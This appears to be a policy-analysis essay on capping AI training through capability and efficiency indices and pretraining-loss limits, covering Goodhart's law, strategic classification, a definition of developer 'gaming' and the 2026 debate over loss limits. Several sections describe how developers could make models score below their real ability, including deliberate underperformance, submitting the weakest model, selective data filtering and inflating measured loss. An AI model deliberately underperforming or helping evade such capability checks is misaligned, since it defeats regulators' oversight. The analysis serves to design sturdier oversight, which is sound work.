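A regulator can make the same mistake in the opposite direction. Suppose it measures ten equally efficient developers, whose scores have the same 2-point spread, and uses the highest M. The top score will on average be 3.1 points too high, and the cap will be about half what it should be. The regulator should check that the highest M isn't a fluke before using it.

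The table also assumes that errors are normally distributed, which makes very large errors rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the strength of Goodhart's law depends on how common very large gaps between the measure and the goal are. When such gaps are common enough, pushing the measure further can be useless for the goal or even harmful. In a basket, a few designs would then score far below their real ability, and a developer that searched widely would eventually find one. The understatement could be much larger than in the table.

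El-Mhamdi and Hoang assumed that the size of the gap is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption. In the case they call benign, the goal and the gap are both normally distributed and the goal varies more. The measure gradually stops tracking the goal at the extremes, but pushing the measure up still improves the goal. In their other case, very large gaps are more common and tend to occur where the goal is low, so pushing the measure up drives the goal towards zero.

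A basket could have a similar dependence if the developers of the most capable models also hid the most. But Majka and El-Mhamdi do not model an adversary, so their results cannot show how a developer that knows the rule would react.

### When developers respond to a published rule

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models people who read a rule and adapt to it. In its opening example, pupils from homes with many books do well at school, so a school might want to count books when deciding whom to admit. Parents who know this can fill the attic with books that nobody reads. In the formal game, a player called Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting candidates, and a player called Contestant can then change its features at a cost. Jury wants to classify Contestant correctly by its original features. Rejection counts as −1 and acceptance as +1, so Contestant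 will bear a cost of up to 2 to get accepted.

Jury's best response is to allow for the change in advance. If parents would buy up to 50 extra books, the school can ask for 50 more than it wants. A regulator that expected every developer to hide three points could add three points to every score. With b = 10, this correction would give the right cap if all developers hid three points. But a developer that hid nothing and had its own cap would get only half the compute it should, which would give it a reason to start hiding points.

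A correction like this requires knowing how much developers can hide before hiding more stops being worthwhile. Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to design a rule when the costs of changing features have a fairly simple structure. They also proved that, for costs in general, no efficient method can get close to the best rule unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows, under a related assumption, that even finding a rule that beats all slightly different ones is hard.

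These are worst-case results, and a practical rule may still be useful without being the best. Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It did better than a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the spammers' costs were only roughly estimated. The costs of gaming a regulator's index would be different, however. Parents have to pay for books, whereas a model that can answer a question can give a wrong answer at no extra expense. The main deterrents for a developer are the risk of getting caught and any lost sales.

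*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies the same feedback but assumes only that the data depend on the rule, without modelling anyone's costs. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate and so make default more likely. The bank can keep fitting its model to new data, but each new model changes the data again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this process settles if the data change only modestly when the rule changes and the function that measures the model's errors meets certain mathematical conditions; otherwise it may never settle.

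Suppose an AI regulator revises the weights in its basket every year to favour the tasks that best predicted general ability in the previous year's models. If coding gets most of the weight, developers have a reason to make their models do badly at coding. Coding scores then become a poor guide to ability, so the regulator shifts the weight to mathematics. Developers restore their models' coding scores and lower their mathematics scores instead, and the weights could go back and forth for years.

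Even if the weights settle, the index may not be as accurate as it could be. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a stable rule, which fits the data that result from using it, from an optimal rule, which has the smallest error once everyone has responded to it. Their example is a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. If μ is the original bias and ε is the strength of the feedback, the stable setting is μ ÷ (1 − ε) and the optimal one is μ ÷ (1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, the settings are 0.25 and 0.33. A regulator that only checked its index against the latest models could accept the stable setting without looking for the optimal one.

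The theory also assumes that the same rule always leads to the same data. AI methods improve every year, so a regulator would find it hard to tell whether scores had changed because of the basket or because of ordinary technical progress.

### A definition of gaming

Hardt and colleagues define gaming as using methods that are "not dishonest or against the rules" but give someone an unintended advantage. This definition usefully includes legal methods, but it may be unclear what advantage the rule's writers intended.

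Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, offer a more precise test. Someone games a rule by changing its prediction without changing the quality it is meant to predict. If the quality also gets better, they call it improvement. Suppose a software company favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. Applicants who contribute more in response are improving if contributing makes them better programmers, but gaming the rule if good programmers just happen to contribute more.

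For a basket, the relevant quality is E, which describes what current methods can achieve, whatever model a developer chooses to submit. By Miller and colleagues' test, anything that lowers M without lowering E would be gaming. But that would include the developer that removed chemistry data because the regulator told it to. A fair definition therefore needs a further condition about the developer's choice:

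A developer games the basket if it makes a choice that lowers M relative to E and would have chosen differently if its scores had no effect on the cap.

This definition of gaming covers choices about training, testing and which models to submit, whether or not anyone lies. It excludes bad luck and ordinary business decisions, even though these can loosen the cap just as much.

### Hard cases

Suppose a developer stops training its model to translate rare languages because few customers want this. If translation makes up a tenth of the basket and the model's translation score falls by 30 points, the basket score falls by three, which is enough to double the cap at b = 10. If the developer would have dropped the skill even if the cap had stayed the same, this is not gaming, and the regulator should adjust the basket without accusing the developer. But if translation earns slightly more than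 it costs, the developer would normally keep it, and the looser cap may be the reason it doesn't. The regulator could check whether the developer also dropped equally unpopular skills outside the basket. If it kept them, its explanation looks weaker.

Safety measures can lower scores too. A developer that removes hazardous biology from its training data may do worse on the basket's biology questions, depending on how cleanly it can separate dangerous knowledge from the rest. If its safety staff would have removed 1% of the data without a cap, and the company removes 5% to get a lower score, only the extra filtering meets the definition of gaming. Even the original 1% should not lower M, because someone else could use the same methods on unfiltered data. The regulator could measure efficiency on subjects that the filter barely affects. This would keep the index accurate without discouraging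 a precaution that the regulator probably wants.

A change of training objective, the quantity that training is designed to raise or lower, is harder to judge. A developer might train a model less on predicting ordinary text and more on completing long tasks with software tools. If the basket consists of short questions, M could fall while E rises. The new objective might be a real advance, a way of hiding one, or both. If it is new to the whole industry, the regulator has no normal practice to compare it with. The regulator could train small models with each objective and test them on the basket and on a wider range of tasks, but efficiency gains can depend on scale, so the results might not hold for large models. The ambiguity is worse if the limit itself refers to a model's error in predicting text.

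Finally, a developer with several models that qualify for measurement might submit only the weakest. Every score would be accurate, but M would fall below E, as it did when the developer chose the lowest of 20 designs. The developer submits models only for the index, so it is hard to say which one it would have submitted if scores had no effect. A reasonable comparison is the model it would show to a major customer, and by that standard submitting the weakest is gaming. The regulator can avoid the question by requiring a list of every qualifying model and choosing which ones to test.

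### Intent, effect or counterfactual choice

A regulator could instead judge developers only by whether anyone at the company meant to lower the score. This fits ordinary ideas of blame, and a memo telling staff to make a model fail its coding tests would be clear evidence. But the regulator would need internal documents or witnesses, and companies could learn not to write such memos. There might also be no guilty person to find if a company used software to search for the most profitable design. If profits depended on the cap, the software could settle on a low-scoring design without any engineer having thought about the basket. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) reviews work on AI systems that pursue a proxy for quality. It concludes that the gap between proxy and quality "widens with pressure" and is a property of the proxy, whatever the optimiser intends.

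Judging by effect would mean asking only whether M is below E. This fits the purpose of the cap, because an understatement of 2.4 allows the same excess of effective compute whether it is deliberate or accidental. But the regulator needs the basket because it doesn't know E, so it would have to compare M with another estimate, preferably one based on evidence that developers do not control. Honest estimates of efficiency growth differ so much that a twofold gap would prove little against any particular company.

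The definition's counterfactual condition is fairer to developers, but it requires the regulator to work out what a company would have done under a different rule. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a rule to encourage real improvement is at least as hard as discovering which features cause a quality and which merely accompany it. A regulator could compare a developer's models from before and after the rule, or look at companies too small for the cap to constrain. These comparisons would help, but customers and technology also change over time, and small companies may choose differently for reasons unrelated to the cap.

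The regulator can use different tests for setting the cap and for punishing companies. When it sets the cap, it should judge by effect, because the danger is the same whatever the cause, and it can correct the index without blaming anyone. Before it punishes a company, it should have good evidence that the company would have acted differently without the cap. Proof of intent would be the most convincing evidence, but a regulator that insisted on it would probably miss a lot of gaming.

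The regulator may also have its own reasons to overlook gaming. In *Goodhart's law*, Goodhart notes that authorities often want to show they have met their targets, and may hold back when they notice manipulation so that they can claim success. If the index puts every developer at or below the ceiling, a regulator that finds gaming has to admit its cap has been too loose.

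## How far basket scores can be separated from general ability

A low basket score is of little use to a developer if the model also gets worse at the work the developer wants from it. If the tests in a basket mostly measured one general ability, it would be hard to lower the score without making the model worse overall. There is good evidence for such a general ability among existing models.

### One scale fits most tests

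Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank AI models. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank in one kind of skill is therefore a fairly good guide to its rank in another.

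People show a similar pattern. Those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied psychologists' methods to AI models released between 2019 and 2025. All 28 pairwise correlations among eight benchmarks were positive.

The single capability number behind the ECI also reproduces most individual scores fairly well. Ho and colleagues report an average R², the share of variation in scores that the number accounts for, of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. These figures measure how well the scale fits the scores used to build it, which is easier than predicting new ones.

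A harder check used results from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models and kept the rest for validation. The R² was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for individual benchmarks with enough data. A capability scale built partly from short exam questions therefore predicted well how models would do on much longer tasks.

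This evidence suggests that a developer could not lower a model's score on a broad basket of tasks very far by accident. It is less clear whether a developer could do so on purpose.

### Why the correlation might not last

The correlations between task scores come from models whose developers wanted high scores on nearly everything. Larger budgets and better methods raised most scores together, and few developers had any reason to let some of them fall. A cap would give developers a reason to lower their scores on the basket's tasks, and they could do this while keeping other scores high, even though the scores rose together in the past.

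The correlations also depend on including models of very unequal ability. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlation between benchmarks when the models span a long period. A regulator judging whether two models are equally capable has to compare models that are close in ability, and among those the correlation is weaker.

Suppose that each score is the sum of general ability and a part specific to the test, and that ability accounts for 73% of the variance. The correlation between two tests is then 0.73. Among models whose abilities are only half as spread out, the variance due to ability is a quarter as large, and the correlation becomes

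(0.25 × 0.73) ÷ (0.25 × 0.73 + 0.27) = 0.40

With a quarter of the original spread, it is only 0.14. Ho and colleagues put the ten best models of late 2025 within about 0.2 units of each other on their scale, while GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart. Different tests could easily rank those ten models differently even without any gaming.

Developers already specialise. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores higher than the scale fitted by Ho and colleagues predicts, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scores lower. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models do better than predicted and several Claude models do worse. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives the name "Claudiness" to the main pattern left over after general ability, which Ho and colleagues describe as strong coding combined with weak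 vision and mathematics. It is striking that a model can be strong at coding and weak at mathematics, since both require careful reasoning and developers would like to be good at both.

This ordinary unevenness would help a developer hide deliberately lowered scores. Suppose that scores on each test have a standard deviation of 25 points across models and that general ability explains 81% of the variance. The remaining variation has a standard deviation of 25 × √0.19, or about 11 points. If it is normally distributed, a model whose scores have not been manipulated will fall at least 20 points below its predicted score on about one test in thirty.

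In a basket of thirty equally weighted tests, a typical honest model would therefore have one such bad result. A developer that deliberately produced three more would lower the basket score by two points and raise the cap by a factor of 1.6 on the reference curve from the earlier examples (b = 10). Only about 2% of honest models would have four results that bad, so the regulator should be suspicious. But the developer could say that it had specialised, and many developers do specialise.

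### A long list of tests can still be narrow

The number of tests in a basket is a poor guide to how hard its overall score is to change. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists 59 benchmarks, but four are versions or tiers of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar ones roughly doubles its weight. A model that is weak at research mathematics could therefore score lower on several entries at once.

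The statistical method can concentrate the weight further on a few tests. A fitted scale like the ECI relies most on tests that separate models sharply. In the Epoch AI methodology, ARC-AGI and WeirdML have the same difficulty but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. If the two were equally noisy and a model scored near 50% on both, a small drop on ARC-AGI would lower the model's estimated capability about 2.6 times as much as the same drop on WeirdML. A regulator using such a scale should work out how much each test counts, because a few tests with steep slopes may decide the result.

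### What choices of training data can do

Every developer has to choose what text to train on, and these choices affect some scores more than others. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, tested how far scores depend on whether the training text uses the same words as the benchmark. They trained models from scratch on four public collections of text and kept the recipe the same. The models had 400 million, 1.33 billion or 3.36 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. For each collection and benchmark, they calculated

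H = −Σ Q(w) × log₂ P(w)

where Q(w) is the share of the benchmark's words that are the word w, P(w) is that word's share of the training text, and the sum runs over the benchmark's vocabulary. A lower H means a closer match.

On all ten benchmarks, collections that matched the benchmark more closely produced higher scores. The best collection also varied from test to test. For the largest models, FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, gave the best results on science questions, but C4, an older collection, beat it on HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of everyday common sense. A developer's choice between respectable collections therefore affects which tests its model will do well on.

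The collections differ in more than their words, so Kim and colleagues ran a second experiment within single collections. They ranked the documents by how closely their words matched seven target tests, then trained models of 1.34 billion parameters on text drawn from the best-matching 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%, or from the whole collection. Every model saw 70 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and they repeated each run three times. With one of the two collections, DCLM, scores on the target tests rose with each step towards stricter selection, by about 14 percentage points for each bit that H fell. Scores on four other tests showed no trend.

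The target scores rose a lot while other abilities stayed roughly the same, which is the kind of separation a developer under a cap would want. But the developer would want to lower scores, and might not be able to do that with as little effect on other abilities. The models were also tiny by current standards. They answered by picking the option to which they assigned the highest probability, and word frequency probably matters less for a large model that reasons at length before it answers.

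### Taking knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The filtered models lacked this knowledge, and much of the gap between them and the unfiltered models remained even after up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

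The filtered models could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt, as it would if they had a search tool. A developer could therefore lose points on a closed-book exam in the basket while customers with a search tool noticed little difference. The result applies to small models and one fairly self-contained subject. Filtering out a subject that many others build on, such as mathematics, would probably do much more damage to general ability.

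Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, did something similar with a much stronger model. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) that the company had removed cyberattack material from training to limit misuse. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, doubling its failure rate. The model still led all models with downloadable weights on the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026).

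Kimi K3.1 Pro's predecessor had scored only 33% on the hacking test, so K3.1 Pro still gained 48 of the 57.5 points it would have gained with the removed data. This is probably because hacking relies heavily on general programming and problem-solving. The result comes from one test of one model, and Moonshot was not under a cap that a lower score could loosen. But it suggests that removing data reduces a skill much less than it reduces factual knowledge.

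The difference matters a lot to a cap. If the hacking test made up a tenth of the basket, a drop of 9.5 points would lower the basket score by 0.95 points and raise the cap by about 24%, again with b = 10. Suppose instead that a tenth of the basket was four-option questions on a subject the developer had filtered out, and the model's score on them fell from 80% to the 25% expected from guessing. The basket score would then fall by 5.5 points and the cap would grow by a factor of 3.5.

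### Reasoning and long tasks

General reasoning should be harder to lower selectively than facts or specialised skills. A model that can follow a long argument and notice its own mistakes will use these abilities both in a mathematics exam and when working on a customer's accounts. None of the experiments on training data lowered this kind of ability without also harming the model's other work. The mixed profile of the Claude models shows that developers can favour one kind of reasoning over another, but those models were still among the best overall.

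Long tasks draw on general ability too, but a model can fail them because of one small weakness. If a model gets each step of a 50-step task right 99% of the time, it will finish without a mistake about 61% of the time. At 98% a step, it will succeed only 36% of the time. A model that lacks one piece of specialised knowledge can also get stuck halfway through a task that otherwise tests general skill.

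*How to game the METR plot*, a post about METR's time horizons, counts only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for the leading models of 2025, so each task is worth about seven percentage points of the success rate there. Its author suspects that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had no successes between two and four hours because most of those tasks were cybersecurity contests and Anthropic was being careful about that subject. This is a guess, but with so few tasks, a safety decision about one subject could plausibly lower a score that appears to measure general ability.

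### Evidence from attempts to raise scores

Developers normally want high scores, so most of the evidence on steering is about pushing scores up. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) identified 27 private versions that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers, before it released Llama 4. A company can inflate its score by testing many versions and publishing only the best result. A company under a cap could use the same method to lower its score, by submitting only the worst result.

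Singh and colleagues also trained models on varying amounts of data from Chatbot Arena. They estimated that even limited extra data could raise performance on Arena-style questions by up to 112%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, did not improve, so the models had mostly learned to please Arena voters.

SWE-bench Verified stopped being useful for different reasons. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) recounts the two that OpenAI gave in February 2026. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Memorised answers inflate a model's score, while faulty tests lower it and hide any further improvement among the best models.

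METR's tasks may have a similar weakness. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* estimates that almost two thirds of the tasks METR used from one of its main collections carry some risk of contamination, meaning that models may have been trained on the material. For about a third of the tasks, the solutions can be found in training data. Contamination would raise some scores and not others, which would distort comparisons between models.

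These practices would matter under a cap even if every developer gave them up. Suppose the models behind the regulator's reference curve had been trained on material like the basket's tasks, and this added five points to their scores. A new model without that training would look five points weaker than it is, and with b = 10 the cap would be 3.2 times too high. The developer would only have stopped preparing for the test, which is not sabotage. The regulator can avoid this problem by training its reference models on data that contain nothing from the basket, and private test sets would help keep the comparison fair.

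### Measuring the best models is hard anyway

METR struggles to measure the best models even though it has no cap to enforce. It makes six attempts at each task with each model and fits a curve to show how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. People also check suspicious runs in case the model passed by exploiting a fault in the scoring. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned from May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks METR had at the time.

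The problem was already visible in March, when Cotra (2026) discussed METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The central estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model solved nearly all of METR's tasks, and few of those tasks were long enough to show its limits. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the exact number literally.

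An interval that wide would be useless for setting a cap. Ho and colleagues give a formula for converting between capability and time horizon:

time horizon = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

By this formula, the two ends of the interval are 0.68 units of capability apart. Using the average value for the effect of compute (k = 0.168), that is a nearly 60-fold difference in training compute. This figure is very rough, because both relationships come from earlier models and may not hold for Opus 4.6. Even so, a regulator would need to detect two- or threefold differences in compute, and this measurement is too imprecise for that.

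The units also cause problems. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were all almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A regulator that treated equal multiples as equal progress would misjudge how much models had improved.

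Human completion times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a consistent error in these times, as large as the usual variation between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An efficiency index could avoid this uncertainty, because the regulator can compare old and new models' success on the same tasks without knowing how long a person would take.

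Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded that the abilities needed for AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR revised its tests in November 2026. The new set includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers to score, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

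Longer and more open-ended tasks can reveal more of a strong model's ability, but failure on them is poor evidence that a developer is gaming the index. A regulator would find it odd if a leading model failed at routine programming, but not if it designed a useless experiment, because models do that even when their developers aren't gaming the index. People also have to mark such work, which is slow, and they may disagree about its quality.

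Benchmarks may also be a poor guide to the work developers care about most. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam thinks this gap is growing. If so, benchmarks overstate progress, and a cap based on them could become too tight, which would give developers a reasonable complaint. A constant gap would matter little for an efficiency index, since it would affect old and new models alike.

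### Which baskets are easiest to lower

Tests differ both in how easily a developer could lower the score alone and in how much the developer would lose by doing so:

| Kind of test | How easy to lower alone | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book facts in one subject | Easy | Little, if users have a search tool |
| One well-known public benchmark | Easy, by no longer preparing for it | Publicity |
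| A specialised skill, such as hacking | Moderate | Some related programming ability |
| Reasoning on many unfamiliar problems | Hard | Much of the model's general value |
| Long and varied practical work | Hard, unless there are few tasks | The work that customers pay for |

This ranking is a judgement based on limited evidence. The first row has the best support, because O'Brien and colleagues removed knowledge and checked what else changed. The last two rows rest mainly on correlations and on the fact that developers sell these abilities.

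The score would be easiest to lower without reducing general ability if the basket were a short list of public, closed-book exams with a lot of weight on a few specialised subjects. A regulator might well be tempted to use such a basket because it is cheap to run and simple to explain. The hardest basket to game this way would contain many kinds of problem, supply the facts needed to solve them, and include work that customers would notice if the model did it badly. It would mostly use tasks that have computer-checkable answers and that good models pass about half the time.

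Limiting the weight of each subject also helps. If no subject made up more than 2% of the basket, a drop from 80% to guessing on one of them would lower the basket score by at most 1.1 points and raise the cap by at most 29%. At a weight of 10%, the same drop would raise the cap by a factor of 3.5. A developer could still lower the basket score by 5.5 points by dropping to guessing on five subjects, but it would have to explain five separate gaps.

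Developers can also deliberately make a model score below its actual ability. Even the broadest basket offers little protection if the model underperforms on every test.

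## The 2026 dispute over limits based on pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers agree not to train beyond certain limits, based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unfamiliar text before the later stages of training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, with three objections and a lot of data that Anthropic had previously kept secret. No developer appears to have adopted a loss limit yet, so none has had the chance to game one. But the exchange is the closest thing to a real test of a capability measure meant to restrain training, and much of it was about whether developers could make their models look less capable than they are.

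### Loss in place of a task basket

In pretraining, a model reads text one token at a time and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss on a passage of N tokens is

loss = −(1 ÷ N) × Σ ln(p)

where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and the sum runs over the whole passage. A lower loss means better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which in this case is 2, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. "Log-perplexity" is another name for the loss.

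Loss has practical advantages over a basket. Nobody has to choose tasks, weight them or mark answers. Using unpublished text also avoids contamination. According to Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for training AI, this is one reason OpenAI preferred loss on its own internal code when it assessed GPT-4.5. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Loss also leaves less room for a model to underperform on purpose. The model answers no questions and the inspector needs only its probabilities, so a developer that wants a bad result has to change the model or the text.

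An efficiency index would use a capability measure to calculate how far a compute cap should fall. A loss limit would apply to the model directly, so a developer could use as much compute as it liked while the loss stayed above an agreed figure. The regulator would not need a reference curve or an estimate of measured efficiency, M. A better training method would let developers reach the limit with less compute but would not change the limit, so they would have less reason to hide their methods. That incentive could return if the regulator based later limits on how quickly developers had reached earlier ones. Under either rule, a developer would benefit from appearing less capable than it is.

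Both proposals respond to the declining value of a fixed compute cap. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, many of them far less. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese article on Kaplan's post, reports that Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in any single run.

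### Pachocki's figures

OpenAI has tracked perplexity since at least 2019, and since GPT-3.5 it has tested its models on internal code that it keeps out of training, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki gives these approximate figures, to which the table adds the perplexity:

| Model or stage | Loss | Perplexity |
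|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Model that began to produce breakthroughs in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Next window for major new abilities (forecast) | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

Pachocki expects the next window to bring "further transformative capabilities" but does not know what they will be. Developers would agree not to cross a first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to the current practice of checking a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow. Several OpenAI employees later explained that this was not yet a specific proposal, as Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, reports. (Davidmanheim is the forum name of David Manheim, who helped write the classification of Goodhart effects.)

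OpenAI may reach the next window soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. An unreleased OpenAI model from November had already reached 0.732. From there, at the recent rate, OpenAI would need about two and a half months to reach 0.70 and four months to reach 0.68.

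*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), written on behalf of the AI Futures Project, lists and answers four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledged. Companies' loss figures are hard to compare. They are also detached from evaluations that anyone can act on; a safety team cannot tell from a loss figure whether a model can break into a bank. Loss figures do not account for advances outside pretraining. Nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach, so it is unclear how much improvement remains.

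Larsen and colleagues are not very worried about the missing floor or the distance from practical evaluations. Both problems make it harder to decide when a limit should start, but Larsen and colleagues think AI development should slow down now anyway. They take the gains outside pretraining more seriously, as does Kaplan.

### What loss leaves out

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on tasks such as solving problems or writing code. Pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. Kaplan compared OpenAI's loss figures with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI):

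| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

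Anthropic had an interest in the argument and calculated the scores itself, but independent figures support the argument. Epoch AI scores o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1 on the public index. It also found that the best scores rose by 14 points a year after OpenAI introduced reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in loss despite being released almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period must therefore have come from later training and from letting models reason before they answer.

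These gains would make loss a very poor basis for an efficiency index. The 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 represent about a year and a half of progress at 14 points a year. With the figures from Ho and colleagues, a frontier that advances by 0.55 units a year and an effect of compute (k) of 0.168, that is equivalent to about 170 times more training compute:

e^(1.57 × 0.55 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 170

This conversion between two scales is rough, and some of the gain came from extra compute in reinforcement learning and from longer answers. But a regulator that treated equal loss as equal capability would have missed nearly all of the gain, even if no developer had cheated.

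Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) that much AI regulation assumed larger pretraining runs were the path to more advanced systems, at a time when companies were turning to other methods. Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may be good enough for later training to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build still smarter systems despite a limit on pretraining loss.

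### Comparing one developer with another

Loss also depends on the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Each token is then easier to predict, so an Anthropic model would have a lower loss per token than an equally good OpenAI model and would appear closer to a loss limit that applied to both.

Suppose two models read the same 1,000 characters. One splits them into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.80, and the other splits them into 320 tokens with an average loss of 0.625. Both have a total loss of 200, so they predict the passage equally well. But a limit that forbids losses below 0.70 per token would allow the first model and forbid the second. A developer could also raise its model's loss per token by switching to longer tokens, without making the model any worse.

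Dividing the total loss by the number of characters removes this problem, because both models then score 0.2. The OpenAI employees who replied to Davidmanheim said that such an adjustment was not difficult. Davidmanheim was more concerned with fairness, arguing that people who want a common rule in good faith should not leave others to explain why it needs adjusting. The same problem may affect OpenAI's own published curve, since the company changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and it is unclear whether the curve corrects for this.

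The choice of text is harder to correct for. Each company measures loss on its own code. Anthropic's figures run from 0.313 for its first Claude model to 0.225 for an internal model in November 2026. These are far below OpenAI's figures, but they do not show that Anthropic's models are better, because a company's code may be repetitive or written in an unusual style, and its own model may have learned from similar code.

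Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily prepare a shared set of texts. The set would have to be broad, because a model that predicts computer code well may be worse at predicting legal documents. For this reason, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark that measures how well language models predict 546 kinds of English text and code. But when a test covers hundreds of kinds of text, somebody has to decide how much each one counts, which brings back one of the problems of a task basket.

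### How easily developers could raise their loss

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can make its loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. 机器之心's account mentions changes to the training schedule or objective, and differences in format between the training text and the test text. These can raise measured loss without weakening the finished model. Neither customers nor the developer's own staff choose a model for its pretraining loss. To lower its score on a broad capability index, a developer would have to make its product worse or lie about it, and an auditor would be more likely to catch the lie.

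Commenting on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman also thought that a developer could easily raise perplexity while doing only trivial harm to the abilities it cared about. Davidmanheim agreed that a developer could easily sabotage its result on a given set of texts, but replied that loss is harder to distort than most other plausible measures. They still disagree about how loss compares with the alternatives.

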